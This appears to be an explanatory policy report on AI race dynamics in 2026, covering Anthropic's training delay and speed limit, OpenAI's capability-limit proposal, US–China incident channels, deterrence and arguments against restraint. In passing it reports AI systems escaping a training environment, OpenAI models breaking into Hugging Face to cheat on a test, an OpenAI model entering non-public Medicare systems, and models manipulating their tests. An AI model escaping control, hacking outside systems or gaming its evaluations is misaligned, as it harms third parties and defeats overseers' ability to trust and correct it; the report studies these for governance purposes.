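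The six-week delay may matter substantially for Anthropic's position in the race, but it probably does little to postpone the danger. The AI Futures Project's model implies that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic has postponed one training run but not the research around it. Its staff, and the AI systems working for them, can keep finding better methods in the meantime.

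Anthropic also adopted a short version of the speed limit as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and that the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same AI Futures Project model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, which is 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The waiting period has a larger effect than the training delay because it applies again to every new model. Its effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only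 slightly worse. All these figures come from one model of AI progress, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how small Anthropic's offer of 14 days was. That reaction is fair if Anthropic never offers more. The offer is more useful as a rehearsal for a legal waiting period, which is roughly how Amodei presents it, and Lifland values it partly as practice.

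Outsiders also have trouble telling whether the training delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake delay. Both are guesses, and a rival deciding whether to slow down in return needs stronger evidence.

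On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal is for now an invitation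 to negotiate, and companies that did so would face problems under competition law.

OpenAI had also slowed down alone, pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. It says that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So the claim that no company can slow down alone is a little too strong. A company with a lead of a few months, or one whose rivals have problems of their own, can apparently pause for a few weeks. Investors do not seem to have minded in Anthropic's case. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a year's delay would be different from a pause of a few weeks.

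### How a conditional promise fails

Companies that have all agreed to slow down may still be tempted to cheat. With the invented numbers from earlier, suppose that two companies agree to slow down for 12 months. A company that secretly races gains an extra 1 a month (4 instead of 3) until the other notices, then loses 1 a month (2 instead of 3) because both go back to racing. Cheating leaves it better off if it stays hidden for more than six months. In practice, the other company would have to notice much sooner to deter cheating, because a lead in AI that helps to build AI could keep growing after the cheating was discovered.

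A more basic problem is that the slowdown may never begin. Two companies may each sincerely promise to slow down if the other does, and still race for years without breaking their word, because neither has slowed down first. Something like this is already happening between companies and governments. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want Washington to act, but Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. China, which is behind, has even less reason to slow down first.

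If each side is waiting for the other to slow down, one solution is a common starting date. Treaties often include one, as the Framework Convention on AI does by binding nobody until five parties have ratified it. A law can set a common date within one country. The other solution is to take turns in small steps, so that nobody ever risks much. Anthropic's 14 days could be a first step if OpenAI matched it and Anthropic then went to 30. But Anthropic would have to include that next step in its offer, as should any company that wants rivals to match it.

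A company can also offer to slow down on a condition that nobody can yet meet. Anthropic's June offer depends on verification across several countries, which does not yet exist, so the company gave up almost nothing by making it. The offer may still be sincere, since a pause that rivals could secretly ignore might well be worse than none, and the institute said it would help build the missing verification systems. Such a promise is probably more serious if the company has named the evidence that would satisfy it and is helping to produce that evidence.

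Anthropic does fairly well on this test. It has named the general kind of evidence it wants, though not how much would be enough, and it has given evaluators access. OpenAI's proposal does worse because it doesn't specify the first limit or who would check it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has also accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, including in Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Such reports are useful, but rivals would learn more from compulsory audits.

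### Does it excuse staying in the race?

Critics see the conditional position as a licence to race. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. It objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that in February the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Some of Anthropic's own researchers had already made similar criticisms. Jacob Coxon left the company, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, publicly agreed that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he believes it is trying its best.

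Amodei's essay of 30 November gives Anthropic's answer to this criticism. He calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition spreads them. He denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But he concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals copy the racing along with the good practices, and that even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what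 superintelligence would require.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough odds to argue that Anthropic should stay in the AI race. If Anthropic thinks that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it wins, and 60 percent if somebody else does, then dropping out alone makes a good outcome less likely. This calculation leaves out the effect of Anthropic's presence on the speed of the race, which Amodei concedes. Suppose that Anthropic has an even chance of winning, and that its presence speeds everyone up enough to take ten points off both figures. The chance of a good outcome if it stays is then halfway between 70 and 50 percent, which is 60, the same as if it left. If its chance of winning were smaller, or its effect on rivals larger, it would do better to leave.

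OpenAI can make the same calculation with itself as the careful company, and so can a Chinese developer. If each believes its own figures, they will all stay in the race, and each will be able to say it is racing only because the others are.

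## The case for starting with incident channels and shared standards

Some dangers of AI do not depend on who wins the race, and rivals could reduce them together while still competing. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company and breaks into a Chinese government network. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American computers and have to guess whether Washington had ordered it, and Washington would badly want them to guess correctly. In September 2026, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either capital only minutes to decide, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

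A promise to warn a rival about accidents is easier to keep than a promise to slow down. A company can gain on its competitors by secretly racing ahead, while a government that hides an accident that could be mistaken for an attack mostly risks retaliation. Shared standards for testing models are also fairly easy to agree to, since a country can usually explain how it tests for a dangerous ability without explaining how to build a model that has it.

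Supporters of this approach often also make a bolder claim, that regular contact over small matters makes larger deals possible. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Recent history supports them on the need for a habit, because a line is little use if the other side won't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined.

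### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May, Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two governments tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, and that China confirmed that AI was discussed but did not say whether it accepted the proposal.

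The day after Trump's summit with Xi in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and an incident channel. An incident channel is a standing line through which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or misuse. The White House announced these measures even though Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he had also posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

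A comparison of the texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China published almost the same two commitments. The main difference is what each side called the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". This would matter in a treaty, because a lawyer could read "super intelligence" as covering either all AI or only systems that nobody has built yet.

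In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave a fuller account, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises the Treasury's text. China's public summary did not mention either topic.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said more narrowly that no *major* military operation should start without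 a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The narrower version would hardly cover a drone that picks its own target. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it will work.

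Xi had made a similar promise in November 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covered less than Bessent's version, but both governments published it.

| Matter | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | In writing, September | In writing, September |
| Incident channel | In writing, September | In writing, September |
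| Exchanging methods for testing models | In the text of Bessent's November speech, as an expectation | Not in the public summary |
| Humans in military decisions | Spoken, by Bessent after Shenzhen | Only a general call for human control of AI |

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, neither government had announced a date for the exchange. Bessent had said the summit itself would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' meeting may have replaced it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

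### What the channel still lacks

The incident channel is for now little more than an intention. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, writes that by several accounts it amounts to an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff. Both men are economic officials, so if an AI agent were loose in a power grid, they would have to find someone who understood the problem before they could say anything useful.

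Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

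Even a well-staffed channel can only pass on what a government knows, and companies may not tell their governments quickly. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. Australia is an American ally, yet its government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An alert to Beijing that arrived three months late would be useless, so for the channel to work, each country probably needs a law that makes companies report incidents within hours or days.

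A warning also has to be believable, because a government that had deliberately launched a cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. The receiving side would want evidence, such as which computers the agent was using and how to shut it out, but the sender might not want to reveal that much about its technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could slow even these.

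### Wagman's warning signs

Countries use an incident channel to report accidents after they happen. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that the two countries should act earlier. She accepts that they will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military use. But neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight, or help someone cause a biological or cyber catastrophe, so she would limit an agreement to those dangers.

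Under her proposal, the two countries would agree in advance on warning signs that AI is approaching such abilities faster than safeguards can keep up. These might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of computing power. When the signs appeared, developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work before any model reached the dangerous ability. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit. She also accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and asks for enough to make cheating risky and expensive.

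Her proposal is the most useful of the modest ones because it connects talking to an actual limit. But it may be less modest than it looks, because developers had arguably set off two of the warning signs before she published it. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Strict thresholds would therefore trigger the limit as soon as the agreement began. To set looser ones, negotiators would have to decide how much further AI can safely advance, which is much the same argument as the one over a speed limit.

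American companies are ahead, so they would also reach any threshold first. If they had to slow down while Chinese companies continued to the same point, the American lead would disappear. Washington would therefore presumably insist that both countries slow down when either reaches a threshold, and Beijing would then have to slow down because of models it had not built and could not inspect.

The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group Wagman chaired, offers a partial model for enforcement. It is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, though no treaty makes them binding. Its members, including the United States and China, assess one another and publicly list countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks warier of doing business there. So rivals can submit to assessment without trusting each other. But a listing hurts because almost every country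 needs foreign banks, and nothing in AI yet gives anyone comparable leverage over both the United States and China.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link, which began working on 30 August. This first hotline carried typed messages, which gave each side time to translate and think.

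The hotline did help to prevent misunderstandings. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. The hotline did not keep American forces from going on worldwide alert during the next Arab–Israeli war, in October 1973, or stop the Soviet Union from invading Afghanistan in 1979. It also did not slow the arms race, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s.

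The original agreement let the two governments decide when to send a message. In September 1971 they added a duty to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. The American–Chinese AI channel imposes no equivalent duties.

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided, and pilots flew low over the other side's ships. On 25 May 1972, the two governments agreed in the Incidents at Sea Agreement that captains would keep clear of the other navy's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Naval officers would meet every year to review complaints.

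Serious incidents became less common, and Sean Lynn-Jones titled his 1985 study of the agreement *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. The officers kept meeting in the early 1980s, when relations were bad. But the agreement did not limit the size of either navy or where its ships could sail. It also did not prevent collisions involving submerged submarines. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

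The naval rules worked partly because a captain could see a breach and knew whose ship had committed it. Governments could make equally precise rules for AI, for example by promising to keep autonomous agents away from each other's nuclear command networks. But an AI agent carries no visible sign of who it belongs to, so they would often struggle to prove who had broken such a promise.

The United States and China have a less encouraging naval record. They signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998, and three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, killing the Chinese pilot. China suspended the consultations in August 2022 over US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Regular talks that one side can suspend to express anger are likely to fail when they matter most.

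### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

During the Cold War, large arms control agreements sometimes came soon after small ones, but this does not show that the small ones caused them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement. The first limits on strategic missiles came in 1972, one day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and they might have signed the test ban even without a hotline.

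A better argument for starting with small agreements is that they make governments build what a larger one would need. To run an incident channel properly, the United States and China would have to define what counts as an incident, require companies to report incidents, and employ technical officials who know their counterparts. A treaty that set limits on AI would need all of that too. The US-Soviet hotline developed somewhat like this. When the two countries agreed in 1971 to report nuclear accidents to each other, they relied on a line that already existed.

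The same test ban also provides the best argument on the other side. It left underground testing legal, and it relieved the public fear of radioactive fallout that had pushed governments to act. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has never entered into force. An AI channel could likewise let leaders tell a worried public that they have dealt with the problem. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gives a reason to expect them to stop there. She told ABC News, for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

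Several kinds of evidence would help show whether small steps on AI are leading to larger ones or replacing them. If they are leading to larger ones, each meeting should produce more precise written terms, and governments should change their own laws to make the channel work. Contacts should continue during disputes, and one of the governments should eventually report an incident that embarrasses it. If small steps are replacing larger ones, leaders will repeatedly announce the same dialogue and cite it when they refuse to discuss limits.

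The evidence from 2026 is thin and mixed. Trump and Xi met as planned in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions, so the contacts survived one quarrel. But the two governments have published no joint commitment on AI more precise than September's, and the details Bessent added are his own account. In an earlier attempt, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The promise on nuclear weapons followed six months later, but no second round of talks took place before Biden left office.

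The channel is worth having anyway, because it costs little and might stop an accident from becoming a war. Relying on it to produce a limit on frontier AI is much riskier. The superpowers took nine years to get from the hotline to their first limits on strategic missiles, whereas Amodei fears an AI botnet could come within a year. Anyone who shares that fear should want governments to negotiate limits now, alongside the channel. Amodei's proposal to the UN Security Council in September was also gradual, but its small first step was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Next would come ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and only then a global alert system.

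## The case against agreements to restrain AI

The Trump administration has agreed to an incident channel with China but opposes going much further, mainly because it thinks limits would make the United States lose its lead. Other opponents have different reasons, some of which conflict. People who expect AI to soon cure diseases object to delay because they think AI is very powerful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues against drastic restrictions partly on the grounds that AI is a more ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet, that will change the world over decades. An answer that satisfies one of these groups may not satisfy the other.

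### Losing the lead

China could take the lead by refusing a limit that the United States accepted, or by accepting the limit and secretly breaking it. Chinese developers are roughly six to nine months behind. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese ones kept up their present pace, China would end the year three to six months ahead. This estimate may overstate the loss, since followers learn from the leader's models and would have to advance without that help once they caught up. It could also understate the loss, because whoever has the best AI can use it to speed up research.

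Companies that want to slow down also worry about losing the American lead in AI. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both called protecting that lead a national security imperative.

This is a very good argument against the United States stopping alone for a year. For a limit that binds both countries, the argument works only if China could cheat for long enough to get ahead, and the American lead gives some protection against that. If Washington took three months to discover a violation and American companies needed another month to restart their work, a cheater advancing at its usual pace would gain four months, which is less than the American lead. If discovery took eight months, the lead would probably be gone. So this reply succeeds only if the parties can check compliance fairly quickly.

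China would have no such protection, because American cheating would immediately put it further behind. Beijing therefore has more reason than Washington to insist on good checks, although American politicians mostly worry about Chinese cheating.

### Leaving it to companies and courts

David Sacks was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. After Amodei's September essay, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he rejected their requests for an antitrust waiver and a government approval process. He thinks market pressure and product liability, the duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product, already discipline the companies. He said of the fears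 about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

Sacks was arguing about American regulation rather than treaties, but his approach has the advantage of speed. Six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord on 29 September, and by early December they had agreed to hire outside auditors before the month ended (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The Framework Convention on AI opened for signature more than two years ago and is still not in force.

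Hiring an auditor is quicker than completing an audit, though, and Stan notes that the companies have no deadline for completing one. They could also ignore the findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives might also have ignored an outside auditor who had no power to stop them.

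Product liability has gaps too. It mainly covers products that a company has put on the market. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so Hugging Face might have to sue for negligence instead. Liability also stops deterring once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which is enough to pay for most accidents but not for a global catastrophe. And an American court would have trouble collecting from a Chinese company that had published a dangerous model's weights.

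From 9 December 2026, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the developer was careless. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks wants. But the EU combines liability with direct regulation of the most capable models through its AI Act.

It is also odd to tell companies to agree not to build superintelligence while refusing them legal protection for such an agreement. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, though a joint limit on the speed of development would still be risky.

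Domestic checks could also have come sooner. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that in May, Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lobbied Trump not to sign an order that would have created government testing of advanced models, and that Trump postponed it indefinitely.

Governments can use both domestic audits and a treaty. Auditors who can tell whether an American company is keeping its promises could also help show this to a foreign government. A treaty adds coverage of developers in other countries, but that coverage is worth little unless someone can check whether they comply.

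### The cost of waiting

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and called preventing life-saving AI a form of murder. Some people who favour slowing down expect equally large benefits from AI. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei guessed that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years.

About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. If AI would also raise world growth by one percentage point, the same delay would leave world output about 1 percent lower from then on, a loss of more than $1 trillion a year.

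One reply is that a halt can let people keep the AI they already have, as the treaty by Scher and colleagues would. That reduces the harm from waiting, but it doesn't help someone with a disease that only a more capable AI could cure.

A better reply is to compare the lives lost to delay with those it might save. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. If a year's delay led to six million deaths, it would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a reduction of about 0.7 points would be enough. People who put the risk at 10 percent or more could easily think a year of careful work would achieve that, while those who think extinction is a fantasy will count only the lives lost to delay.

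The calculation holds only if every developer actually delays. If one secretly carried on, the danger would arrive almost as soon as it would have without the delay, and everyone else would have given up the benefits for little gain. This reply, too, depends on compliance that others can check.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and companies to take a long time to adopt AI, because organisations change slowly and mistakes in medicine are serious. If they are right, a year's pause in developing frontier models would delay the benefits by less than a year, since users would still be catching up with existing models. This argument does not require accepting that AI is dangerous.

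### Who would hold the power

A worldwide limit on AI would need a body to enforce it. That body would know where the world's large data centres are and would need some way to stop a developer that ignored the limit. Its most dangerous power might be granting exemptions, because an exempt project could lawfully build the strongest AI in the world. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto an exemption, so an Indian developer would need consent from the governments of its two strongest competitors.

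Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries is a bigger danger than powerful AI, Roytburg reports. He had a practical reason to say so, because when his staff tried to use closed American models to defend against the OpenAI break-in, the models' safeguards blocked them, and they used an open Chinese model instead. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about restricting AI to a few trusted developers, since a failure at one of them could affect everyone. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving its defences against cyberattacks.

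The best reply is to separate checking from punishing. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check whether countries are diverting nuclear material, but the agency has no army and must leave punishment to governments. An AI inspectorate could work similarly. It could be small and fairly harmless if counting chips and visiting large data centres were enough. If it also had to monitor researchers, as MIRI's proposed inspectorate would, the objection would be much harder to answer.

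A related objection is that leading companies will shape the limits to suit themselves. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together, and that the Trump administration calls the request "moat-digging". China similarly accuses the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build an AI monopoly.

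The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column published under Erick Erickson's name, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as an example of regulatory capture because it approved no new major American airline in 40 years. The column accuses Anthropic of seeking the same kind of protection, though Erickson discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it. The column also points out that audits are a fixed cost. A $5 million audit would take half the revenue of a start-up that makes $10 million a year, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company that makes $10 billion.

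Rules that apply only to frontier training would avoid most of that harm. A start-up that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford an audit too. Open models are harder to accommodate. Developers cannot monitor a model's users once they have published its weights, so a rule that required monitoring would amount to a ban on open models.

The type of limit also affects who benefits. A limit on how fast developers may improve keeps the leaders ahead, while a fixed ceiling on capability lets the others catch up. At their present pace, Chinese companies would reach today's American level in under a year. A leading company that only wanted to protect its position would therefore prefer a speed limit. But rivals benefit from a ceiling only if the leaders stop there, so rivals too would need a way to check that they had.

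### Deterrence instead of agreement

Some strategists think fear of sabotage could restrain governments without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

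A country that tries to build a superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger its rival's survival, or keep control and use it against the rival. Both possibilities give the rival a reason to stop the project, perhaps first by covertly sabotaging a training run, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with missile strikes on data centres. If each government expects the other to respond this way, neither has much reason to start such a project.

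The threat of attack strengthens the case for a halt, because a government that expects to control superintelligence may not fear building it but might still fear an attack. Let *V* be the government's gain from an undisturbed project, *D* its loss from an attack, and *q* the chance that an attack stops the project. Building is worthwhile when (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *qD*. If *q* is 80 percent, the gain must be more than four times the loss.

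But *q* may be much lower, because the rival has to notice the project, decide to attack and succeed. If the chances of these were, hypothetically, 90, 50 and 70 percent, *q* would be about 32 percent, and building would be worthwhile even if the gain were only half the loss.

Rivals can see a large data centre from a satellite, but they cannot tell whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a superintelligence. A better training method would be even harder to detect. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to rely partly on espionage, and also suggest AI-assisted inspections. Deterrence therefore requires much of the same information as a treaty. A government that misread the evidence might bomb a harmless data centre.

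It is also unclear what should provoke an attack. A missile launch is an obvious event, but AI takes over AI research gradually. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, which a Chinese official could see as ordinary automation or as the start of a bid for superintelligence. If the threshold is vague, a developer can cross it without provoking a response, or provoke one without meaning to. The two governments could agree on a clear threshold, but then they would be negotiating the kind of limit that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

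*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence risks military escalation, and that the risk could grow as companies improve their security. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain. Anthropic delayed its latest pretraining run partly to protect its models better. Such security makes theft less likely, but it could also leave a frightened rival with fewer options short of war. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reduce the danger by having governments explain in advance how they would escalate and by putting data centres far from cities. These precautions are sensible, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil would still be an attack on a nuclear power.

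MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what governments may do without an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### What might change opponents' minds

Some members of the Trump administration have shifted a little on AI safety, apparently because a new model frightened them, but they have not accepted a permanent rule. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* later reported that a new frontier model had led officials to reconsider. In 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model and paused the launch of OpenAI's 5.6. Yet weeks later the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that a central agency to approve models was "never, never going to happen under President Trump", according to PYMNTS's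 *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*.

Sacks would probably be harder to persuade. He has complained that METR, the evaluator Amodei favours, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A more independent auditor might answer part of that objection. But in August he called voluntary standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", referring to the private body that polices American stockbrokers, and warned that they could become compulsory and disadvantage open models (Benzinga, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026). Five weeks later he welcomed the White House accord, which includes outside evaluators, because companies were "accepting responsibility". He seems willing to accept checks that companies choose for themselves. By his own reasoning, it should count against his position if companies broke those promises, or if people harmed by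 AI could not get compensation.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. These companies could answer his doubts by supporting a law that slows them down and gives them no exemption.

Reliable checks could in principle resolve Trump's worry that China would overtake the United States, but they might strengthen his objection to a "globalist scheme". Checks strict enough to reassure him about China would presumably have to apply to American data centres as well, and the more access foreign inspectors had, the more the agreement would look like the scheme he rejects.

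## What countries without frontier AI want from an agreement

Trump objects to an agreement that would give foreigners power over American AI. Most governments are already subject to similar foreign power, because the most capable AI they can use comes from American or Chinese companies.

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, compared with five speakers four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Their views differed. President Lula of Brazil warned that a few technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively, and Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" (Jahangir and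 Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

Still, five fears keep coming up, and each goes with a demand:

| What governments fear | What they ask for |
|---|---|
| Harm from an accident in another country | Protection |
| Lasting dependence on foreign models | Access to AI and the means of building it |
| Limits that freeze the present ranking | A right to develop their own AI |
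| Coercion by states with far stronger AI | A promise of non-coercion |
| A US–China bargain made over their heads | A vote on the rules |

### What lies behind the fears

On 21 September, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office. Most were European, but leaders from Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore also signed. The signatories asked for compulsory testing before a model's release, independent evaluation, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crossed capability thresholds. Australia had already had the kind of accident that others fear, the OpenAI break-in at Medicare, which its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made public two days after signing.

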